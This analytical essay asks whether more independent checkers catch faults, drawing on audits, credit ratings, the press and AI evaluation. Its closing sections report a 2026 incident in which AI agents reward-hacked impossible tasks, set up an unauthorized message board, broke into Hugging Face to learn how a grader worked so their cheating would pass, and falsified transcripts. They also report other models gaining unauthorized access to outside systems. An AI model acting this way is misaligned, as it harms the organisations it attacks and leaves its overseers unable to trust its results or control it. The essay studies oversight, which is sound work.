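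In their model, an action has a true value that nobody knows. Each agent estimates the value with some random error, independently of the others, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each agent has probability *p* of estimating that it is beneficial, at least one acts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is the same as the detection formula, except that one "success" now causes the harm. With a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts 16 percent of the time. With four agents, at least one acts about half the time, and with five, 58 percent of the time. The action happens whenever the most optimistic estimate is positive, whatever the other agents conclude. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in the 1850s, and only one landowner, Thomas Austin, had to do it.

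Agents who know about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. If they also know that good and bad actions are equally common and usually of moderate size, each agent in a group of two should act only if it estimates the action's value at more than 0.54. In a group of four, the threshold rises to 1. Agents can also vote or agree to wait, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar produced safety guidelines the next year.

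The curse also works in reverse when each agent can block an action. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four think valuable, so the outcome depends on the member with the lowest estimate of its value. Complementary suppliers can likewise block useful projects as well as harmful ones.

Following the majority would also silence some people who ought to speak. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably opposed it. They accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, perhaps because people were too deferential to authority for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, emphasizes that concession. For AI, the objection is strongest when the unilateral act is a warning,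 because having more potential whistleblowers makes it more likely that one will come forward. A mistaken warning is also usually easier to correct than a mistaken release, since nobody can recall published model weights.

### Shared blind spots

In June 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost power in all four engines over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) recounts that volcanic ash had clogged every engine, and that they restarted only after the plane had sunk below the ash cloud. In 1996 a number too large for the software shut down the guidance computer of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket. An identical backup took over and failed for the same reason a few milliseconds later.

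The detection formula needs one change to allow for such cases. Suppose that with probability *c* all the organizations share one fate, so that either all of them notice the fault or none does, and that otherwise they act independently. At least one then notices with probability

*cd* + (1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *d*)ᴺ).

With *d* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.5, five organizations find the fault 57 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent if they were fully independent. A thousand would find it only 65 percent of the time, slightly less often than three fully independent ones. In this model *c* is also the correlation between any two organizations' results, so researchers could estimate it from data on how often different AI models make the same mistakes.

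Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply similar reasoning to the techniques that developers use to make models safe. If ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, and nine of the techniques add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses are shared. One is that developers may be unwilling to accept the worse performance that safety requires.

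They infer that a technique with unusual weaknesses can deserve priority over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The same is true of organizations that check AI systems. If five organizations with *c* at 0.5 find a fault 57 percent of the time, adding a sixth of the same kind raises that to 59 percent. Adding a fully independent one instead raises it to 63 percent, even if that organization is only half as good, with *d* at 0.15.

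However, independence is hard to design. Engineers try to achieve it by having separate teams build the backup in a different way, or by using different inputs, such as air pressure, radar and satellite for an aircraft's altitude. Downer reports that differently designed backups fail together less often than identical ones but more often than independent ones would. Teams with similar training tend to arrive at similar designs and to consider the same conditions unusual. Two AI evaluators that hire from the same universities and run the same tests may have this problem even if they share no owner or funder.

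Acting alike is an advantage when suppliers are substitutes. If five developers make a single shared decision half the time and decide independently otherwise, they all refuse a harmful buyer with probability 0.56, compared with 0.33 if they always decide independently. A common rule binding every frontier developer would push *c* toward 1 and restore most of the protection lost as the number of suppliers grows. But if the rule is wrong, every developer would make the same mistake.

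### Developers as checkers and as sources of harm

A new frontier developer could check other developers' systems, but it also builds another system that could go wrong. Aircraft designers face the same problem with engines. Downer imagines a plane that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. The chance of disaster per flight is 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the added protection against losing every engine. Boeing used more realistic figures for its 777 and also concluded that two engines were safer.

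A similar calculation is possible for AI developers. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance per year of building a system with a dangerous fault, and each of its rivals has a 30 percent chance of noticing it. The table shows the expected number of faults per century that no rival notices.

| Developers | Unnoticed faults if rivals check independently | Unnoticed faults if rivals share one fate half the time |
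|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 18.5 |

If developers check each other's systems independently, adding a second and then a third increases the number of unnoticed faults, and it takes seven developers to bring the number below what it would be with one. Every additional developer increases the number if they share blind spots. Third-party evaluators avoid this problem because they don't build systems of their own. One developer and four evaluators as skilled as the rival developers would leave only 1.2 unnoticed faults per 100 years, or 2.4 with shared blind spots.

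The table probably overstates the benefit of having many developers, since its figures are based on the assumptions that competition does not make any of them careless and that rivals can examine one another's systems. On the other hand, it counts only faults, leaving out the danger that a single developer misuses its power and the help that rivals could give after something goes wrong.

### Shirking, false alarms and retaliation

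Unlike engines, people may behave differently when they know they have a backup. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could reduce security. Each new guard might be working for the terrorists. Guards might also relax in the belief that their colleagues would do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking.

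Sagan's third concern was that people who feel safer take more risks. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's account of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals failed in cold weather. Four senior managers at the company that made the rocket boosters had wanted to postpone the launch but changed their minds when an official reminded them that each joint had a second seal. The cold disabled both. An AI company could make the same mistake by releasing a riskier model because five evaluators had approved it.

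The harm from shirking depends on how quickly each guard's effort falls as more guards are added. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examined Sagan's numerical example, in which a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Two guards together are 84 percent effective, five are 56 percent effective, and six are useless. But if each new guard instead makes the others 5 percent less effective than they were, five guards are 99 percent effective. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was right, and proposed using mock attacks to find out. Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in *How a System Backfires* and found that infiltration could make adding guards reduce security, but shirking on its own only wasted effort.

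More checkers also produce more false alarms. Suppose one AI system in a hundred has a dangerous fault, and each checker wrongly reports a fault in 5 percent of sound systems. Among 1,000 systems, a single checker might catch about 3 of the 10 faulty ones and wrongly flag about 50 sound ones. Five such checkers working independently would together catch about 8 faulty systems but flag about 224 sound ones. If a regulator acted only when at least two checkers agreed, false alarms would fall to about 22, but it would catch only about 5 of the faulty systems.

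Fear of retaliation lowers *d*. If evaluators who depend on a developer for access report only half of what they find, the chance that at least one of five exposes a fault falls from 83 percent to 56 percent. Having more evaluators may also reduce this fear, an effect the formula leaves out. Bunn observed that guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away, so reinforcements can make each of them more willing to fight. Similarly, a developer can easily drop one critical evaluator but would have more trouble dropping five that agree, so each of the five would have less to fear from publishing its findings.

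## What happened in other industries when the number of checkers changed?

New competitors can change how existing checkers behave, but the formula for detection assumes that each checker stays as skilled and honest as before. Economists have studied such changes in news outlets, credit rating agencies, vehicle testing stations and pollution auditors. More news outlets make it harder for a government to hide a scandal, but faulty cars pass more easily in neighborhoods with more testing stations. Much of the difference comes from who chooses the checker and who pays.

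### Why silencing many newspapers costs more

Economists call it media capture when a government controls the news by rewarding outlets rather than censoring them. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how much a government must offer to capture the media, depending on the number of outlets. In the model, every outlet has the same proof that the government is bad. Outlets that publish it share the audience equally, and if even one publishes, all voters find out and the government loses the election. The government can privately offer each outlet something in return for silence.

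Suppose a government wants to suppress a story that would earn $10 million for an outlet that published it alone, and there are four outlets. The government has to pay each outlet $10 million to stay silent, because any of them could publish alone once the other three had agreed not to. This is more than the $2.5 million each would earn if all four published. The total is $40 million. If staying in office is worth $35 million to the government, it won't pay, and the story comes out. With three outlets, the total would be $30 million, and the government would pay them all.

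In general, the press stays free if

*n* > *r* / (*τa*),

where *n* is the number of outlets, *r* is what staying in office is worth to the government, and *a* is what the story is worth to an outlet that publishes it alone. The remaining term, *τ*, is what it costs the government to deliver one dollar's worth of benefit to an outlet. It is low if the outlet's owner has other businesses that the government can help. Until 2003, for example, the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers and stood to gain from limits on car imports. If *τ* is 2 in the example, silencing two outlets already costs $40 million, so two are enough to keep the press free. Making outlets harder to pay can therefore do as much as doubling their number.

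Besley and Prat also let outlets choose how much to spend on reporting. The government then buys only the outlets good enough to find the proof. If a bad government can afford to silence three outlets, it loses office only when the fourth-best outlet also finds the proof. Many weak outlets add little protection in that case.

In another version, the government bribes outlets with access, such as an exclusive interview with the prime minister. An interview is worth less to each outlet when many others get one too, but being the only outlet to break a scandal is worth just as much. Having more outlets therefore also protects against this kind of bribe.

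The evidence for the model is weak. Across 88 countries, national leaders had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the top five newspapers held more than 75 percent of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher where ownership was concentrated, at 3.5 against 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 6. Besley and Prat call these comparisons crude and do not claim that concentration caused the differences. Causation may well run the other way, if corrupt leaders who stay in power for a long time hand the newspapers to a few friends. The model also leaves out bias that comes from readers or reporters. Besley and Prat cite other research in which having more outlets makes the news more slanted, because each outlet caters to an audience that wants to hear its own views.

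### What Peru's spy chief paid

Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of Peru's intelligence service, ran the country in the 1990s in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. Peru had opposition parties, courts and a free press, and Montesinos bribed people in all of them. He kept careful records of the bribes, some on videotape. McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to compare the size of the bribes. The owner of a television channel received about 100 times as much as a judge or a politician. One channel's bribe was five times the total for all opposition politicians. McMillan and Zoido conclude that Montesinos regarded the news media as the strongest check on the government.

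The prices also reflect how rich the sellers were. According to passages of the study quoted in Infospigot's *Monetizing Democracy*, judges received one and a half to four times their official salaries, while a few thousand dollars a month might not have impressed the wealthy owner of a television channel. Another reason for the gap is that Montesinos could replace an expensive politician with a cheaper one, since he needed only a majority in Congress, but he could not replace a television channel this way, because any one channel could broadcast a scandal even if the rest stayed silent.

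That is roughly how the government fell. Montesinos had not bought Canal N, a cable news channel with few subscribers. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him handing cash to a congressman. Opposition politicians had obtained the video, so a small outlet was enough to break the story. Larger channels could not ignore it for long. Fujimori called new elections within days and was out of office by November.

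### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top to D for default. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business for decades. Agencies charged investors for ratings until the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for one subscriber to share a rating with others. Since then, the companies that borrow have paid for the ratings, and investors have used them for free.

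Politicians and regulators often called for more competition among credit rating agencies, and from the late 1990s a third agency, Fitch, provided it. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used that variation to study how the two older agencies responded.

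Ratings from the older agencies rose where Fitch's share grew. When that share grew by 14 percentage points, about one company in five was rated one step higher. The figure was one in nine when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time. Ratings rose more for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

The ratings also became less informative. In one of the study's comparisons, companies that Standard & Poor's rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade, in markets where Fitch had a small share. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. The link between a bond's rating and the interest rate investors demanded was also about a third weaker where Fitch had a large share.

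Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations. A default can take years to expose a bad rating, so an agency is careful mainly because it expects a good name to earn money in the future. A new competitor takes some of that future business, which leaves the older agencies with less to lose by pleasing a client today. Becker and Milbourn doubt that companies caused the change by shopping for a lenient agency and hiding the worse ratings, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate nearly all public American corporate bonds whether or not the company pays.

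Fitch did not choose its markets at random, so something else may have both attracted it and made ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch grew faster in booming industries, or in ones where companies' accounts had become worse predictors of default. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, added controls for differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings, so the harm from Fitch's entry is in dispute. Results for government debt are also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that ratings from the two leading agencies were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

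Competition also seems to have improved some kinds of financial checking. Becker and Milbourn cite a study which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency challenged a monopolist. They also cite evidence that competition helps among stock analysts. The investors who use analysts' forecasts indirectly pay for them, and the forecasts soon turn out right or wrong, whereas a corporate bond that an agency rates may not mature for 20 years.

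### Emissions tests in New York

Drivers in New York State have to get their cars' emissions tested, and they can choose any of thousands of private stations, most of which also repair cars. The state sets the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price but can compete by being lenient. A driver who fails is 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and repairs and servicing for a single car can be worth more than $2,000 a year.

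Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Since only 7 percent of cars fail, that is about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising until a station had about five rivals.

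Stations close together might pass more cars for innocent reasons, so the researchers looked at cases in which competition should make no difference. Some stations test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, so they have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby, and neither did pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. New stations, which must win customers quickly to survive, responded to rivals several times as strongly as established ones.

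The effect of competition also depended on how easy it was to cheat on the test. A mechanic can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes, but this also resets sensors that need many miles of driving before they work again. Cars from 2000 and earlier could pass with two sensors unready, while newer cars could have only one, which made cheating harder. Having rival stations nearby raised pass rates for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones. This suggests that making a test harder to fake can remove most of the harm from competition, even when the customer still chooses and pays the station.

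The study inferred cheating from statistical patterns and did not catch individual stations doing it. The effect of competition is also small compared with the overall problem. Earlier studies of an older kind of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that 20 to 50 percent of cars that should have failed passed through fraud. If there were fewer stations, the remaining ones would still have the same reason to please their customers.

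### Changing who chooses and pays

None of these studies can fully separate the number of checkers from their incentives. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closest, because it changed how auditors got their work and pay without adding auditors. Since 1996, the state's more polluting factories have had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the regulator. Engineering colleges usually audit the most polluting group. The experiment studied the group just below it, which private firms audit. On paper, the system had strong safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and the regulator could take away the license of any auditor who cheated.

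The safeguards did not work. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but taking the measurements properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The state had many competing auditors, with dozens of firms working in the two regions the experiment covered.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random instead of letting it choose one, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges did unannounced "back-checks", repeating a fifth of the measurements, usually within a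 couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

The table shows how many readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, fell between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit. An auditor inventing a reading might choose a number in this range to avoid attention.

| Factories | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Back-checks just below the limit |
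|---|---|---|
| Chose and paid their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Had an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

At factories that chose their own auditors, 7 percent of the auditors' particulate readings were over the limit, compared with 59 percent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent.

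Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at factories they were assigned to than at factories that had hired them. Each firm had the same staff and expertise in both cases, so the result is not explained by better auditors joining the new system.

The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about half that if the most extreme readings are capped. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst offenders.

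The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to depend on one another. An assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeating them would do little if factories could keep hiring lenient auditors. Paying auditors for accuracy seems to have helped separately, since reported pollution jumped when it began. The experiment lasted only two years, and with more time auditors and factories might have found ways around the new rules.

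India has since adopted part of the idea. Its national Environment Audit Rules took effect on August 29, 2025, and Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that they provide for random assignment of auditors. The article also expresses doubt about whether there will be enough capable and independent auditors to assign. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

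### Company audits

The market for auditing large companies is much more concentrated. Eight large accounting firms dominated it in the 1980s. Mergers and the collapse of Arthur Andersen left four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit nearly all of the biggest listed companies in the United States and Britain. The audited company chooses and pays its auditor, as in Gujarat.

Arthur Andersen's history is a reason to doubt that competition is the main cause of lenient checking. If it were, these firms should be strict, because each has a valuable name to protect and clients have few alternatives. Andersen was one of the five largest firms in the world when it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that was hiding huge debts. Enron paid it roughly $50 million in 2000, a small part of the firm's revenue but very important to the office that handled the account. Losing its reputation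 destroyed the whole firm in 2002, but that risk had not made the people in charge of the audit careful enough.

Andersen's collapse left only four large audit firms. Closing another could leave some companies unable to find an auditor, especially since a firm can't audit a company to which it sells certain other services. The firms know this, so regulators' threat of closure is less credible than it would be in a market of twenty.

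After Enron, the United States limited the other services that auditors can sell to their clients and set up a body to inspect and fine auditors. Three former heads of the securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. The history of company audits can't show whether four firms check better or worse than eight would, because companies have chosen and paid their auditors throughout.

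### What carries over to AI

Having more checkers helps most when they are expensive to buy off and can investigate without permission. It can do harm when the organization being checked chooses and pays its checker. The credit rating studies suggest that who pays matters even when the number of agencies stays the same. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

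Some checking of AI resembles journalism. Academics, reporters and rival developers can test a public chatbot or an open-weight model without asking its developer, and publish what they find. They all have access to similar evidence, so a developer that wanted to hide a fault would have to silence all of them. Besley and Prat's argument for having many media outlets applies well here. A rival may exaggerate a fault, but others can check its claim by repeating the test.

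The argument is much weaker for systems that a developer uses only internally. In the press model, every outlet already has the proof, and the government can only pay it to keep quiet. For internal AI systems, access is both a reward for friendly evaluators and the only way to learn anything, so an evaluator that the developer shuts out has no proof to publish.

Even evaluators who find a fault may be cheap to buy off. Suppose that exposing the fault would cost a developer $1 billion in delayed sales, and that an evaluator who exposed it alone would gain $5 million in new funding. If the developer can transfer money without extra cost, then under the press formula more than 200 evaluators would need to have the same proof before buying them all became unprofitable. These figures are invented, but an AI evaluator usually has less to gain from exposing a scandal than a newspaper that can sell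 the story to millions of readers. A rule that actually prevented evaluators from taking anything of value from the developer would keep even a single evaluator from being bought.

Expertise is also scarce. If only three organizations can find a subtle fault in a frontier model, a developer has to win over only those three, however many others publish weaker tests. A government that can afford to silence the three best newspapers is in the same position. This scarcity also limits how much random assignment could help. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but a developer that knows its evaluator will be one of three can cultivate all of them in advance.

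Concentration among developers makes this worse. A New York testing station that fails a car risks losing one customer out of hundreds. An evaluator that earns equal fees from five frontier developers risks losing a fifth of its income if it offends one of them. If mergers left only two developers, it would risk losing half. Paid evaluators could become less independent as the number of developers falls, even if the number of evaluators stays the same.

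Competition among paid evaluators need not lead to leniency. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis 2023) uses a theoretical model to show that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specializing. AI evaluators might specialize too, for example in biological weapons or cyberattacks, which would make it hard for a developer to replace an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

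AI testing also lacks the reliable measurements that made cheating visible elsewhere. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same instruments and compare the readings. A second AI evaluator could repeat the first one's tests on a saved copy of the same model, which would expose invented results. But no instrument measures misalignment directly, so both teams could run the same inadequate test and honestly agree. A developer could also look for an evaluator whose methods are unlikely to find many problems, without asking anyone to lie.

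Finally, Gujarat's factories had a reason to care what the auditors wrote. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of them. An accurate report on an AI system would put less pressure on its developer if no government could delay the system's release or shut it down.

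## Who can detect a fault inside another company's AI system?

Someone looking for a fault in another company's AI system usually sees only what the developer chooses to show, whereas a pollution auditor can measure a factory's emissions directly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the attack but didn't know whose agents were behind it. OpenAI had records of what the agents were doing but took another week to connect those records with the attack.

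### What outsiders can see at each level of access

There are five main levels of access. The second, an application programming interface (API), lets a tester's own software send requests to a model. The fourth includes transcripts, which record what an agent did and, if complete, the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

| Access | What an outsider can examine | Faults it can reveal | What stays hidden |
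|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The finished product, with its safeguards on | False or harmful answers, and ways around the safeguards | Unreleased models, and behavior without the safeguards |
| API | A released model, with thousands of requests and the tester's own instructions | How often a fault occurs, and in what conditions | Usually the model's full reasoning |
| Weights | A copy to run, retrain and take apart | Abilities that safeguards conceal, and some signs of deception in the model's internal activity | Where a fault came from, and how the developer uses the model |
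| Training and testing records | Tasks, rewards and transcripts | Cheating during training, and incidents that nobody noticed at the time | What managers knew and decided |
| Work inside the company | Staff, internal monitoring and unreleased models | Ignored warnings and weak supervision | Whatever the company keeps from its visitors |

Tests of OpenAI's public products would probably have missed the fault in its agents. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that its models' tendency to attack the computers around them during such tests can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. If a model attacks in one run out of ten without them, a tester needs 22 runs for a 90 percent chance of seeing an attack. If they reduce the rate to one in a thousand, the tester needs about 2,300 runs. Outsiders also could not have tested the model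 behind most of the attack, because it was an unreleased research prototype.

Even a copy of the weights would not have explained where the behavior came from. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that these models had already been gaming their tasks during training. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, obtained the original and copied it. AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

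### Who noticed what between May and July

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed something | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not become clear until July |
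| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | They shut the service down and made repairs, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by unknown AI agents | It had already stopped the attack |
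| July 17 | OpenAI learned of the break-in | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data were safe |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigated a new alert and found stolen Hugging Face credentials | It contacted Hugging Face, which recognized some of them |

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in, which took place between July 11 and 13, but had difficulty understanding what they saw. Some employees had seen the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet know about it when testing resumed. Agents set up a new one the next day. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

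Hugging Face detected the attack without access to OpenAI's systems because the attack left traces on Hugging Face's own systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security data, and a combination of signals revealed the intruder. Its staff then tried to analyze more than 17,000 log entries with leading American models. The Stack reports that the models' safeguards interfered because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines.

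The two companies identified the culprit by combining their evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found on July 20, and its own investigation turned up the name of an OpenAI server, so it might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help. But a victim can detect a fault only after it has caused harm outside the company that built the system, and a less capable victim might not have noticed the attack.

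Journalists depended on what the two companies published. In the summer, The Decoder reported that at least a week had passed between the first problematic behavior and OpenAI's realization that its models were responsible. OpenAI's report in late August dated the first sighting to May, almost eight weeks before that realization. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) then covered the June 27 alert.

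### What six days inside OpenAI showed

OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings from six days at the company's offices. About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task but took part anyway.

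The investigators disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions, and it gave much the same explanation in its August report. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked. Agents that had already found a way to produce the answers expected the grader to reject them, so they looked for a way to make cheating appear legitimate. This is a more worrying fault than looking up answers, because an agent that can deceive a grader may also deceive the people who rely on the grader's results.

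OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators came back twice and eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including those of nearly all the agents that used the main message board. They substantially expanded and revised their report each time.

OpenAI set the period under review and could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work. The seven questions both sides agreed on did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether the company's safeguards were adequate, or how well it had investigated itself. One OpenAI researcher told the reviewers that agents had been trained to cooperate with one another in certain cases, which might explain some of what happened, but investigating this was outside their scope. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account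 of why its staff let the test continue in June.

Wijk and colleagues reported that they had noted anything important that OpenAI removed. They could not send requests to the research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

The investigators' tools were another weakness. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It produced over a thousand pages and made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. They saw no sign that it had lied but could not rule it out. Some of the evidence was also unreliable because agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, though all the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

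### What the UN panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its conclusions on September 21. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to do so. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel found that stopping the agents this time did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate how likely one is.

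The panel acknowledged that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this emphasis treats a company's failure of oversight as "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes". They would put more weight on corporate liability.

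The timeline supports both views. An experienced safety auditor with access to OpenAI's alerts and staff could have asked why the test continued after June 27, without knowing much about machine learning. But the agents returned to the same behavior after OpenAI's repairs, which is harder to blame on one bad decision. Understanding that behavior requires transcripts and people who can interpret them. The panel had to work from the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and earlier research, so it was also limited by what OpenAI had chosen to reveal.

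### How one disclosure led to others

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records, according to the software developer Willison (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. On July 30, it reported three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. That is about one run in 23,500, so an outsider who checked a random thousand transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six.

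Anthropic's first search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. The set included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company had by then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

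Preparing records for an outsider had therefore exposed a fault before the outsider read them. OpenAI's disclosure had a similar effect without giving anyone new access to Anthropic, because Anthropic learned from it what to look for. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that two other AI developers made disclosures after OpenAI did. More developers means more companies that might discover a new kind of fault first, but the others benefit only if the company that finds it discloses it.

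### Rival developers as checkers

Rival developers employ many of the people best able to find a subtle fault in a frontier model, and they gain customers when a competitor looks careless. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company switched off some of its safeguards for the other's tests, and both published their results in August.

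Each company found faults in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, although OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more wrong answers. Because the companies had built their tests separately, each might catch faults the other had overlooked.

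However, both companies worked through APIs on models that were already public. An exercise like that could not have found the message board at OpenAI or Claude's break-ins, and no rival discovered either of them. Three days after OpenAI's first announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details about the attack, which suggests that they had no way of finding out for themselves.

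Rivals may also keep quiet about problems they share. OpenAI states that reward hacking occurs in every current frontier language model, so a developer that criticizes a competitor for it invites questions about its own models. Anthropic's disclosure is evidence against this, but it came after OpenAI had taken most of the criticism. It is harder to know whether a developer would be as open about a fault that no competitor had admitted.

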